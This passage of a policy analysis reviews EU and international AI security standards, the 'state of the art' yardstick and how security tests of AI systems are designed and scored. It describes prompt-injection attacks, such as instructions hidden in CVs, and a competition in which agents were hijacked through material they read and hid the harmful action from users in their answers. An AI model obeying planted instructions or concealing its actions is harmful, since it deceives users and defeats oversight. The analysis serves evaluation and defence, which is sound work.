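For each step, the draft specifies inputs, a requirement, an output and assessment criteria. This gives an assessor more to check than a general duty to consider risk would, but the evidence is still mostly documentation. *Deep Dive Session Security Controls* (D'Amato, 2026) explains that manufacturers demonstrate compliance with EN 40000-1-2 through documented outputs of the process. Angelo D'Amato is rapporteur for a companion standard, EN 40000-1-4, under which the evidence will come from the product itself. That standard will be a catalogue of security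 controls at various levels, and the risk assessment will determine which control a product needs and at what level.

The catalogue is not due until 30 October 2027. Until it is published, manufacturers of products without their own standard have an official method for choosing controls but no official list to choose from. In this respect prEN 18282 is better designed, because it puts the analysis and the measures in one document.

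Both standards share a weakness: the company that pays for the protection also judges how much it needs. The company can get this wrong without lying. When nobody has good data on attacks, it can easily defend rating the likelihood of an attack "low" instead of "medium", and the lower rating may save months of work.

### A fixed baseline: ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out thirteen principles with detailed provisions under each. Provisions that use "shall" are compulsory, and those that use "should" are recommended. The standard covers AI systems intended for deployment, whether or not they are high-risk under the AI Act, but excludes those built only for academic research. It is not one of the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act.

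Many of the compulsory provisions are easy for an assessor to check without judging risk. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for model components they pass on, so that recipients can tell whether anyone has altered the components. They must also record where public training data came from and how they obtained it. Developers and operators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use.

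Other provisions are compulsory but vague. One requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Adaptive attackers have beaten published defences so often that no provider of a language model could meet this provision if an assessor took it literally. Since ETSI gives no threshold, each assessor will have to invent one, and two assessors may reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

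In practice, the baseline is not the same for everyone. Individual provisions reintroduce the risk assessment that a baseline was supposed to make unnecessary. Operators consider cost and their own corporate risk tolerance, among other things, when applying controls. Developers must give confidential training data and model weights "proportionate protections". ETSI also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

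Where the list of requirements really is fixed, it suits some systems badly. A museum's chatbot and a tool that screens asylum applications would need the same hashes and the same disclosure policy. The museum might find these requirements a nuisance, but they are far from enough for the asylum tool. That tool plainly needs independent security testers, which are only recommended.

### Graded levels: IEC 62443

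IEC 62443 has four security levels, each tied to a type of attacker. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same means and knowledge, but with extensive resources and high motivation.

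The operator of a plant divides it into zones, assesses the risk in each and sets a target security level for it. Suppliers state the level their products can provide. The operator can then compare a zone's target with the level a product can provide and, after installation, with the level the zone achieves. A zone may need different levels for different subjects, such as level 3 for access control and level 1 for confidentiality.

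The standard lists concrete features for each level, so the assessor has a narrow question with a clear answer. In the part on whole systems, a system at level 1 must identify and authenticate its human users. At level 2 it must do so for each user individually, so the night shift cannot share a password. Level 3 adds a second factor, such as a code from a device, for access from untrusted networks, and level 4 requires the second factor on all networks.

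Security levels of this kind would help buyers of AI systems, who could ask for a level 3 recruitment tool and compare offers. None of the headings in prEN 18282 mentions such levels, and they are hard to write for AI. In an industrial plant, a second authentication factor makes a stolen password much less useful whatever the plant produces, but no filter for language models is dependable enough for a committee to require it at level 3.

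In a factory, the operator knows the zone and sets the target security level, but an AI provider would have to set the level itself. It would need either to choose a level that suits the most demanding use it foresees or to state in the instructions which uses the level does not cover.

### Attacker strength: Common Criteria and EUCC

The Common Criteria come closest to measuring how hard a product is to break. Evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs, and easier attacks get fewer points. An attacker with "Basic" potential can carry out an attack that scores below 10. The bands above that are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and beyond High (25 or more).

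Here is how two attacks on AI systems might score under the general scale.

| Factor | Hidden sentence in a CV | Extracting patient data from a medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An afternoon: 0 | Three weeks: 4 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted design details: 3 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Easy to obtain: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
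| Total | 0 (Basic) | 14 (Moderate) |

The developer states in advance which level of vulnerability analysis the product should pass. A group of buyers or manufacturers can also write a common profile for a type of product. At levels 1 and 2 the product must resist attackers with Basic potential, at level 3 Enhanced-Basic, at level 4 Moderate and at level 5 High. If the extraction attack is the easiest one that works on the medical model, the model passes at level 3 and fails at level 4. A recruitment tool fails at every level if a hidden sentence can fool it.

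An independent laboratory searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, so the result does not depend on the developer's opinion of its own risks. Under EUCC, levels 1 and 2 correspond to the assurance level "substantial" and levels 3 to 5 to "high". Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme such as EUCC can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them and once the scheme's reference is published in the Official Journal.

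The method has worked well for smart cards and passport chips, which change slowly and do one thing. It suits AI systems less well. A certificate applies to a particular version, but the recruitment tool gets a new model every month. The developer also chooses what to submit for evaluation and can leave out the part that reads documents from outsiders.

The scoring assumes that an attack either works or doesn't. It has no obvious place for a prompt injection that succeeds in 2% of attempts, although that rate matters because an applicant who applies under fifty names can expect one success on average.

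AI is also changing what the points mean, because expertise and time are measures of human effort. Kurakin and colleagues found that stronger models make stronger attackers. An amateur with access to a strong model may soon do in an evening what took an expert three weeks. The medical model's score would then fall from 14 to 4, even though the product had not changed.

### "Appropriate" security and known vulnerabilities

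The AI Act scales its security requirements to the risk, and Article 15(5) names no measure that every high-risk system must have. Annex I of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) likewise begins by requiring products to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity "based on the risks", and recital 8 calls for requirements that set objectives and favour no technology.

The Cyber Resilience Act also adds duties that vary much less with risk. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, whether the product is a toy or a firewall. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the attacks and a final report within 14 days of a fix. It must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. cyberresilienceact.eu's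 *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) sets out both the reporting and the vulnerability-handling rules.

The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is the best-known fixed duty, but it also depends on risk. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's copy of the *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the ban applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment and "where applicable".

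The definition of "exploitable" narrows the ban further, to vulnerabilities that an adversary could use effectively under practical operational conditions. D'Amato cites the Commission's published answers, under which a product need not be free of all vulnerabilities and the ban applies at the moment the manufacturer places the product on the market.

The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) treats all copies of a program as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers it. Later versions keep that date unless they change the product substantially. If researchers find a flaw a week after launch, the manufacturer has to handle it under the Act's duties on vulnerabilities, but the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities does not apply again when the next customer downloads the program.

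The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is awkward to apply to language models. People in the field know that prompt injection works, and attackers use it in practice. If a model's general inability to separate instructions from data counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, a strict reading would keep every product that feeds untrusted text to a language model off the market, which hardly anyone can have intended.

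A workable reading would apply the ban to specific flaws that the manufacturer can remove and leave the general weakness to the risk assessment. For example, the ban would cover a hidden-text trick that a simple change to the document reader would stop. The European Commission does not settle the matter in the March draft, where it mentions the relationship with the AI Act only as a possible subject for later guidance.

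### When meeting the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

Under Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a provider can avoid proving the same security twice if three conditions are met, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)* reproduces. The product must meet the security requirements of Annex I, Part I, and the manufacturer's processes must meet those of Part II, on handling vulnerabilities. The EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act must also demonstrate that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

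The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) mentions only the two parts of Annex I in its summary. It leaves out the third condition, which matters most for AI systems, and so makes the route look easier than it is. A recruitment program may have encrypted storage, secure updates and a good disclosure policy and still be trained on poisoned records. According to Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and, where relevant, fundamental rights. The most obvious way to show that a product meets the third condition is to apply prEN 18282 once it is final, so the route reduces paperwork more than security work.

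Many high-risk systems cannot use the Cyber Resilience Act route. The Act covers products with digital elements, and Recital 12 includes cloud services only if they are part of such a product. For software as a service, the recital refers to Directive 2022/2555. A recruitment program that customers install on their own computers can use the route, but the same program offered only as a website probably can't. The Act also excludes medical devices, which rules out most diagnostic systems.

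The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules for recruitment tools, so a provider that wants to rely on that law must comply with it early.

Even where the route is open, the AI Act still governs accuracy and robustness. Taylor Wessing adds that the AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies to both sets of requirements, so the provider goes through one procedure. Products that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical are an exception. If the AI Act would let the provider of such a product do its own assessment, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures can still apply to the cybersecurity requirements.

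### Flexible or fixed rules

Industry has mostly argued for flexibility. In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, asked the Commission to require patches only for vulnerabilities that affect security in a product's intended use. It also asked the Commission to count good vulnerability handling as mitigation when a manufacturer cannot fix a known exploitable flaw with a remote update before sale.

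The European Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act gave industry part of what it wanted. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes the greater flexibility in managing vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Freshfields, the manufacturer decides when to fix a flaw by weighing its danger against any genuine reason for a short delay, for example that an immediate fix would needlessly take a critical system offline.

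There is a good case for scaling security requirements to the risk. A rule that forced a hospital supplier to shut down a working system for a minor flaw would harm patients. Flexibility also avoids waste. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that manufacturers need not redesign older products if the risk assessment shows that existing measures deal appropriately with the risks. And AI systems vary so much that any single list of requirements would include items that make no sense for some of them, such as a monthly check of customers' data for a tool that never retrains on it.

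The claim that flexible rules help small firms is weaker. The European Union lists proportionality for small companies as one aim of the Cyber Resilience Act, and a small firm does benefit if it can skip measures it doesn't need. But it first has to show that it doesn't need them, which takes expertise. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, risk assessment is where smaller firms struggle, and the Commission's guidance contains 67 practical examples, with small firms as the priority audience. A company of eight people may well prefer a list of twenty measures to working out for itself which ones it needs. Large companies have security departments and lawyers, so they are better placed to use the flexibility.

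Fixed rules are also easier to verify. Two assessors will agree on whether a provider has published hashes for its model, but they may well disagree on whether the provider was right to call data poisoning unlikely. Market surveillance authorities, which will check only a fraction of the systems on sale, can review more files if most checks have a yes-or-no answer.

It is less certain that fixed rules are harder to evade, because companies can still argue that a system isn't high-risk, pick a low security level or submit a harmless component for evaluation. But an authority can see these moves and ask, for example, why the evaluated component excludes the document reader, whereas it may never notice a threat that is missing from a risk assessment.

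The final prEN 18282 could require every provider to address each listed threat or explain why it considers the threat irrelevant. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires a manufacturer to justify in its technical documentation why an essential requirement does not apply to its product. A few measures could be compulsory wherever they can apply, such as recording where training data came from and limiting permissions to what the task needs. These measures cost little and do not depend on defences that may soon stop working. The provider would choose and scale the remaining measures according to the risk, and an assessor would at least know which threats the provider had considered.

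## The state of the art as the yardstick

A risk assessment identifies which attacks matter, but not how good a provider's defences can be expected to be. The AI Act and the draft standards use the state of the art as the measure for this. Principle 4 of prEN 18282 aims at mitigation in line with the state of the art. A provider therefore need not achieve what is not yet possible, but it cannot rely on practices that were normal five years ago. The range between these limits is wide, and the EU uses more than one definition of the state of the art to narrow it.

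### The definition

Clause 3.2.7 of prEN 18228, the risk management draft, defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" for products, processes and services, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". The wording comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, an international vocabulary for standards work. According to a note added in the draft, the state of the art is currently and generally accepted good practice and need not include experimental or technically immature research.

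The definition excludes a measure supported only by a single impressive paper, since one paper is not a consolidated finding. It also excludes a method that has only run in a laboratory, since there is little experience with it. Because the definition refers to a given time, a measure can meet it when the provider chooses it and no longer meet it two years later.

The European Commission's request for the AI standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), uses almost the same words. The definition itself includes acceptance as good practice but leaves out "generally". The omission could matter in a dispute, because a panel of experts may accept a practice long before most companies do. The Commission also asks for common terms across all the standards, so "state of the art" should mean the same in prEN 18282 as in prEN 18228.

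### Where the AI Act uses the term

Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) notes that Recital 74 applies the same yardstick to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Commission's 2021 proposal put the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" in Article 9, on risk management, according to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023). In the final Act it is in Article 8 and so applies to every requirement for high-risk systems, including security. Outside the high-risk rules, the Act also uses the phrase in Article 50, on marking AI-generated content, and refers to the "state of the art", without "generally acknowledged", in Article 55, on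 evaluating the most capable general-purpose models.

The state of the art can raise what a provider has to do, but it also sets a point at which the provider may stop. Makers of medical devices must reduce risks as far as possible, a duty that in theory has no end. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that, in practice, a manufacturer can offer its use of state-of-the-art measures as evidence that it has met this duty. They expect the same for high-risk AI.

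### Three levels in German law

German lawyers distinguish three levels of technical strictness, and the classic text on them is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of the planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar had challenged its first construction permit. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only if it took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The court had to decide whether parliament should have set a more specific requirement.

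The court upheld the law. It held that rigid safety rules would hinder both technical progress and the protection of fundamental rights, and that some legal uncertainty was therefore tolerable. It then compared the phrases a legislature can use to keep a law up to date.

If a law refers to the generally accepted rules of technology, authorities and courts only have to find out what most practitioners think. That is fairly easy, but the rules lag behind the technology. A reference to the state of the art avoids the lag, because a measure needs neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice, but authorities then find it harder to establish the facts. The Atomic Energy Act uses the strictest phrase, "the state of science and technology", which the court read as demanding the best possible protection.

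*AI at work* (2021) introduced these levels into the discussion of AI standards and argued that suitable standards can give manufacturers and users more legal certainty. The levels might require the following against prompt injection in a recruitment tool.

| Level | What an assessor has to find out | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners do | Filter suspicious text and test against a list of known attacks |
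| State of the art | Which measures work, even if few companies use them | Keep decisions about permitted actions out of the model and test against attackers who adapt |
| State of science and technology | Which precautions researchers consider necessary | Take all of them, or leave the language model out |

prEN 18228 defines "state of the art", which is the name of the middle German level, but the note to the definition is closer to the lowest. The Constitutional Court said that the state of the art does not require general recognition, whereas the note describes it as what people generally accept. A German engineer who reads the term in its familiar sense will therefore expect more of providers than the drafters do. The German levels don't bind anyone interpreting EU law, but they show that the word "generally" can lower the standard expected of providers.

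Even the strictest level leaves a residual risk. The court accepted that authorities could license a reactor although nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. It added that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be. Since the court accepted some residual risk for a nuclear reactor, a provider of recruitment software has little basis for arguing that the law is unworkable because it allows some risk to remain.

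### A stricter meaning for the most advanced models

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that model providers can use to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover five to fifteen companies. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". They may use something less advanced only if it conclusively rules out the risk. The techniques they use to test whether their safeguards withstand attack must also be at least state of the art.

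*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Code's definition of "state of the art" as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". A technique can be at the forefront of research while still experimental, so the Code's meaning is close to the strictest German level. The same phrase could therefore require OpenAI to use a method that researchers published last month, while requiring a maker of recruitment software to do no more than practitioners generally accept.

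The difference is defensible because a handful of very large companies can follow the research, and a failure in one of their models can affect millions of people. But it can cause confusion when a recruitment tool runs on such a model, because the chapter covers models and not the systems that others build from them. The model's provider has not tested the tool's document reader or its access to applicants' files. The tool's provider therefore tells readers very little about its own product by documenting that it uses a model with state-of-the-art security.

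### A promising defence that few companies use

CaMeL, the design in which ordinary code decides whether an action may use a piece of data, did well in its designers' tests. Suppose hardly any company has yet built it into a product. It would probably still be state of the art under the Code's definition, and it might well be under the middle German level. It probably would not be under prEN 18228, because most of the evidence comes from its designers, it has had little use in real products, and it is not generally accepted.

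This caution has some merit. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked also had good published results, and most of them failed against attackers who adapted to them. If "state of the art" had meant the best result in the literature, providers would have had to install defences that did not work.

Although CaMeL's design may be experimental, the principle behind it, that a program should have no more privileges than its task needs, has been ordinary security practice for decades. A provider that disregards this principle has ignored accepted good practice.

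Knowledge of a threat can also become state of the art before any defence against it does. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, treats knowledge of the risk sources it lists as part of the state of the art but labels some of the countermeasures "experimental". By the same reasoning, a provider must deal with prompt injection even if it considers every available filter immature. The provider can restrict what the model may do, have a person check the results or not use the model at all.

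No rule determines when a new defence becomes state of the art. Reasonable signs would be that outsiders have attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, that several companies have used it for a year or more, and that a public body recommends it. Independent attacks should count most, since popularity alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

### Who has to show it

Until the Commission cites prEN 18282 in the Official Journal, every provider has to show for itself that its system complies. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), discussing the text before its final adoption, notes that a provider who does not rely on standards must explain how its system meets the requirements. The final Act keeps this duty in Article 17. A provider that has not used CaMeL would have to show that its own measures are adequate, but it would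 not have to prove that CaMeL is immature.

Once the standard is cited, the presumption of conformity means the authority must show that a provider should have used a newer defence, which would be hard if few companies use it. This is convenient for providers, but it also removes much of their reason to look for anything better than the standard requires.

### Replacing a technique under Principle 3

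Principle 3 covers the opposite case, in which an established technique is "not reasonably attainable" and the provider justifies an alternative in its technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's stated reason in the draft is that techniques and tools for AI security are still evolving and are not equally mature or available for all types of system.

For example, a hospital that reads thousands of large scans a day may find randomised smoothing too slow for its diagnostic system. The provider could record the computing time it measured and choose other protection against manipulated scans. It might train the model on manipulated images, accept scans only from the hospital's own machines and have a radiologist read every one. This justification is credible because the measures address the same attack. A recruitment firm that finds adaptive testing too expensive and puts a warning in the manual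 instead has a weak justification, because a warning does not test the system.

The principle leaves open whether cost can make a technique unattainable. For medical devices, the European Commission has insisted that manufacturers reduce risks without regard to economic considerations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that some consultants responded by advising clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. Assessors of AI systems would do better to accept cost as an argument and check the figures, since companies will consider cost anyway and assessors can only challenge calculations that are in the file.

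The Code of Practice is stricter about substitutes than Principle 3, which requires a justification but not equal protection. Under the Code, signatories who want recognition for an alternative method have to show that it provides equal or better safety or security. Principle 3's looser requirement makes sense where no equal substitute exists, but the remaining risk is then higher, and the provider has to include the difference in its judgement of residual risk under Article 9. Otherwise that judgement would leave out the protection lost because a technique was unavailable.

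Principle 3 is also formally weak because it is in the draft's introduction, and under the drafting rules for European standards an introduction contains no requirements. An assessor who wants to reject a poor justification will need to rely on a numbered clause, most likely Clause 12.6 on documenting measures and testing. The committee could solve this by moving the principle into Clause 10 and stating there what a justification must contain.

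### Standards that lag behind attacks

Standards take years to agree. The consultant's blog post *AI security standard 27090* points out that work on ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on security threats to AI systems, began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. ISO/IEC (2026) published the guidance on 14 October 2026. The definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282 had to come from an unfinished version of that guidance. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027 as planned, it will have taken more than three and a half years from the Commission's first request. Google DeepMind's attack with a swarm of sixteen agents became public six months after the draft went to enquiry.

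The usual reply is that a good standard prescribes a method rather than a list of defences. Clause 8 of prEN 18282 requires a provider to identify the relevant threats, which can include threats unknown when the committee wrote the text. This approach works for threats but less well for tests, because a test that was demanding in 2026 may be easy to pass in 2028, and a provider can then comply fully with the standard while using an outdated test. The only heading in the draft that mentions the evolution of threats is in Annex A, which is not binding.

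Faster revision would help more. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. A European standard must go through national comments and a Commission review, so it can hardly match that pace. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the planned publication of prEN 18282, so a later revision will probably need a new or extended request.

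ISO/IEC 27090 can fill part of the gap, at least for knowledge of threats. It applies to organisations of all types and sizes that develop or use AI. According to ISO's abstract, reproduced on the web page *ISO/IEC 27090*, it covers threats such as data poisoning and model theft, and established cybersecurity practices remain essential. The standard's stated scope includes describing how to detect and mitigate threats, but not ranking defences by maturity. After October 2026, a provider can no longer plausibly claim that data poisoning is an obscure academic concern. A provider that cites a defence described in the guidance has some evidence that experts take it seriously, but no evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

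### Weak common practice

In a young field, most companies may be doing too little. In early 2025, practitioners tested defences against prompt injection with fixed lists of known attacks. An assessor who judged systems by that practice would have approved ones that an adaptive attacker could break in most attempts.

Standards can make the problem worse. If the committee writes a weak practice into a standard because it is common, that practice becomes the official measure of what is good. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call the term "state of the art" vague to the point of circularity, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or set it. In the 2021 proposal, the state of the art included what harmonised standards reflect, while in its 2025 request the Commission asks for standards that reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art.

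The definition of the state of the art refers to the consolidated findings of science as well as to experience, which gives an assessor one way to challenge common practice. For example, providers commonly test only with a fixed list of attacks, and an assessor can object that this contradicts the research on adaptive attacks. The assessor could not have made this argument before that research existed.

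Article 9(5) separately requires the residual risk to be acceptable, and a provider cannot show that it is merely by pointing to competitors who accept the same risk. If every available defence lets one attack in twenty through and a successful attack can kill a patient, the provider may have used the state of the art and still have no right to sell the system.

Eder and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify as state of the art. They propose that the wider community of experts should decide, not the providers alone. A measure would have to be technically feasible, strike a reasonable balance between effect and burden, and be open to independent scrutiny. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI supervision, would assess proposals with the help of a scientific panel. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) adds a public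 register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

The plan is meant for the few providers under the Code and would be difficult to extend to high-risk systems, which are far more numerous and are used in fields from hiring to surgery. No office could assess the measures for each one. Expert approval doesn't guarantee that a measure works either, because peer-reviewed defences have also failed. But a register organised by type of attack could serve many products at once. A small company would benefit more from reading in it that outsiders had broken a certain filter than from another definition of the state of the art.

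### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

An assessor who wants to compare a system with the best available needs a common way of measuring both. To help provide one, Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to work with stakeholders such as metrology authorities (the bodies responsible for reliable measurement) to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article sets no deadline and does not require anyone to produce a benchmark.

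Paragraph 2 names accuracy and robustness, but not cybersecurity. It also mentions "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include an attack success rate, though the Commission could start with other metrics. A recital of the EU AI Act draws a parallel with EU law on measuring instruments, which protects fairness in trade by keeping measurements accurate. The comparison fits accuracy better than security because attackers, unlike goods on a scale, can respond to improvements by changing tactics.

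Little seems to have come of the provision so far. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks or what form they would take. According to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, the Commission's research arm has published six studies with scientific methods and benchmarks, but they concern the rules for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose and validate metrics but leave the decisive choices to providers.

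Even with a benchmark, someone still has to decide which errors matter and how many are too many. One example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

A shared test would give "state of the art" a more definite meaning. If the best recruitment tools resisted 95% of the attacks in that test and one provider's tool resisted 60%, an assessor could ask that provider to explain the gap. As long as each provider picks its own attacks, two tools may both score 95%, and the assessor would be unable to tell which is better protected.

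## What security tests can and cannot show

A result such as "95% of attacks blocked" depends on which attacks the testers chose, what they knew about the system, how many attempts they had and what they counted as a success. Changing any of these can change the figure severalfold, even when the system stays the same.

### What Clause 11 covers

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence for compliance into controls, which are procedures and documents, and tests, which are observations of how the system behaves. The only method it lists for robustness to attacks is red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The assessor examines whether the provider has done red teaming, so a provider could satisfy the check by confirming that it did and giving the date.

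Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 is entirely about testing, with separate headings for five kinds of test. For a recruitment tool, these tests might look like this.

| Heading | Possible test of a recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| 11.4 Poisoning resistance | Add falsified hiring records to a copy of the training data and see whether the provider's checks catch them |
| 11.5 Adversarial | Submit CVs with planted instructions and compare their scores with those of clean copies |
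| 11.6 Confidentiality | Query the tool to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data |
| 11.7 Model or algorithm exploitation | Look for flaws that applicants could use, such as higher scores for longer CVs |
| 11.8 Composite and red-team | Let experts combine any of these methods and invent new ones |

The headings on adversarial testing are the most detailed. They cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating what the attacker knows. Clause 11.2 concerns "life cycle triggers", which matter for a tool that its provider retrains every month. ETSI's baseline standard also treats testing as a repeated task. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, developers must test before release, and operators are expected to test again before deploying the system. HackerOne sells such tests, so it has an interest in this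 reading.

Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, shares a page with two other kinds of test and the start of Clause 12. That leaves little room to set a numerical pass mark for each type of attack, so providers will probably have to set most of these marks themselves.

### Choosing the attacks

The threats that the provider identified under Clause 8 are the natural starting point for testing. If the recruitment tool reads documents from strangers, a test that doesn't plant instructions in those documents leaves out the most obvious attack.

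*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) proposes four criteria for an informative test. The paper is about the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models, but the criteria also suit security tests of high-risk systems.

- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions. The testers send CVs through the same upload page and document reader that applicants use, instead of pasting text straight into the model.
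- Sensitive: the test can detect meaningful differences. If every product on the market blocks all the attacks, the test can no longer tell a good product from a mediocre one.
- Specific: the test concerns the risk in question. For a recruitment tool, the testers measure whether an applicant's rank rises, not whether they can make the tool swear.
- Rigorous: the test measures what it is supposed to measure, and a second team would get a similar result.

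### What the attacker knows

ETSI's report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* has a separate heading for techniques that need zero knowledge of the system. An attacker without this knowledge sends inputs and observes the outputs. At the other extreme, an attacker has the model and can study it for as long as they like.

Many tests fall between the two. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants tried to hijack AI agents through the material the agents read. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. They could see which tools the agent had used so far, but not their full definitions.

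Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound. The bound applies only to single-turn attacks, because participants could not continue the conversation and adjust to the agent's reply.

A provider should not underestimate what an attacker can learn about its system. An applicant who knows only the name of the recruitment tool could take out a trial subscription and practise on it for a month. If the provider built the tool on an open model, the applicant can also download that model. A provider that assumes in its tests that attackers know little should therefore explain in the test report what prevents them from learning more.

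### What counts as an attempt and as a success

The competition's success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 attempts. Participants looked at the agent's response to each and submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The researchers report the rate per attempt, which is fairer because it includes failed practice attempts.

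The measured success rate depends just as much on how the test defines success. In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if it passed two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model assessed, among other things, whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the second check, so the published rate was 8.5%.

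Requiring concealment makes sense for an assistant whose user reads its answers. For a system that acts unobserved, the relevant figure would be 16%. A provider that quotes the lower figure for such a system would understate its exposure by half, even though that figure is accurate.

### Why the criterion comes first

Suppose a provider runs 300 attacks on its recruitment tool and six succeed, a rate of 2%. If the provider had set a limit of 1% beforehand, the tool has failed. If it had set no limit, it can decide that 2% is quite good for the industry. It can also re-examine the six successes and conclude that four were unrealistic. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who have spent a year on a product readily find reasons to discount a bad result.

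Setting a target number is not enough, because the provider can adjust the test until the result meets the target. The provider should therefore write down in advance the set of attacks or the method for generating them, the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts, the definition of success, and the rule for ending the test. Dziemian and colleagues similarly chose the score an attack had to exceed with their language-model judge based on experience in earlier competitions, and did not tune it on the new data.

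The rule for ending a test is easy to overlook. A system that fails against 1% of attacks has a 37% chance of resisting all 100 attacks in a test. If the provider runs five such tests with fresh attacks and submits only the best result, there is about a 90% chance that the submitted result will show no failures. An assessor should therefore ask for every test the provider has run, including those it stopped early.

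After a failed test, the provider will normally fix the weaknesses it found and test again, as it should. But repeating the same 300 attacks only shows whether those attacks still work, so the second test needs new ones.

### How much a clean test proves

Assume that each attack in a test has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

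(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. The bound is about 10% after 30 failed attacks and about 0.1% after 3,000. The test can rule out rates above the bound at that confidence level, but the bound is not an estimate of the actual rate, which may well be lower.

Anthropic found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of all the scenarios the agent will meet, the rule implies that up to 2.3% of them could still be vulnerable.

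The formula applies only when no attack succeeds. With one success in 300 attempts, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, so a provider that discards a single success as a fluke makes its reported result considerably better.

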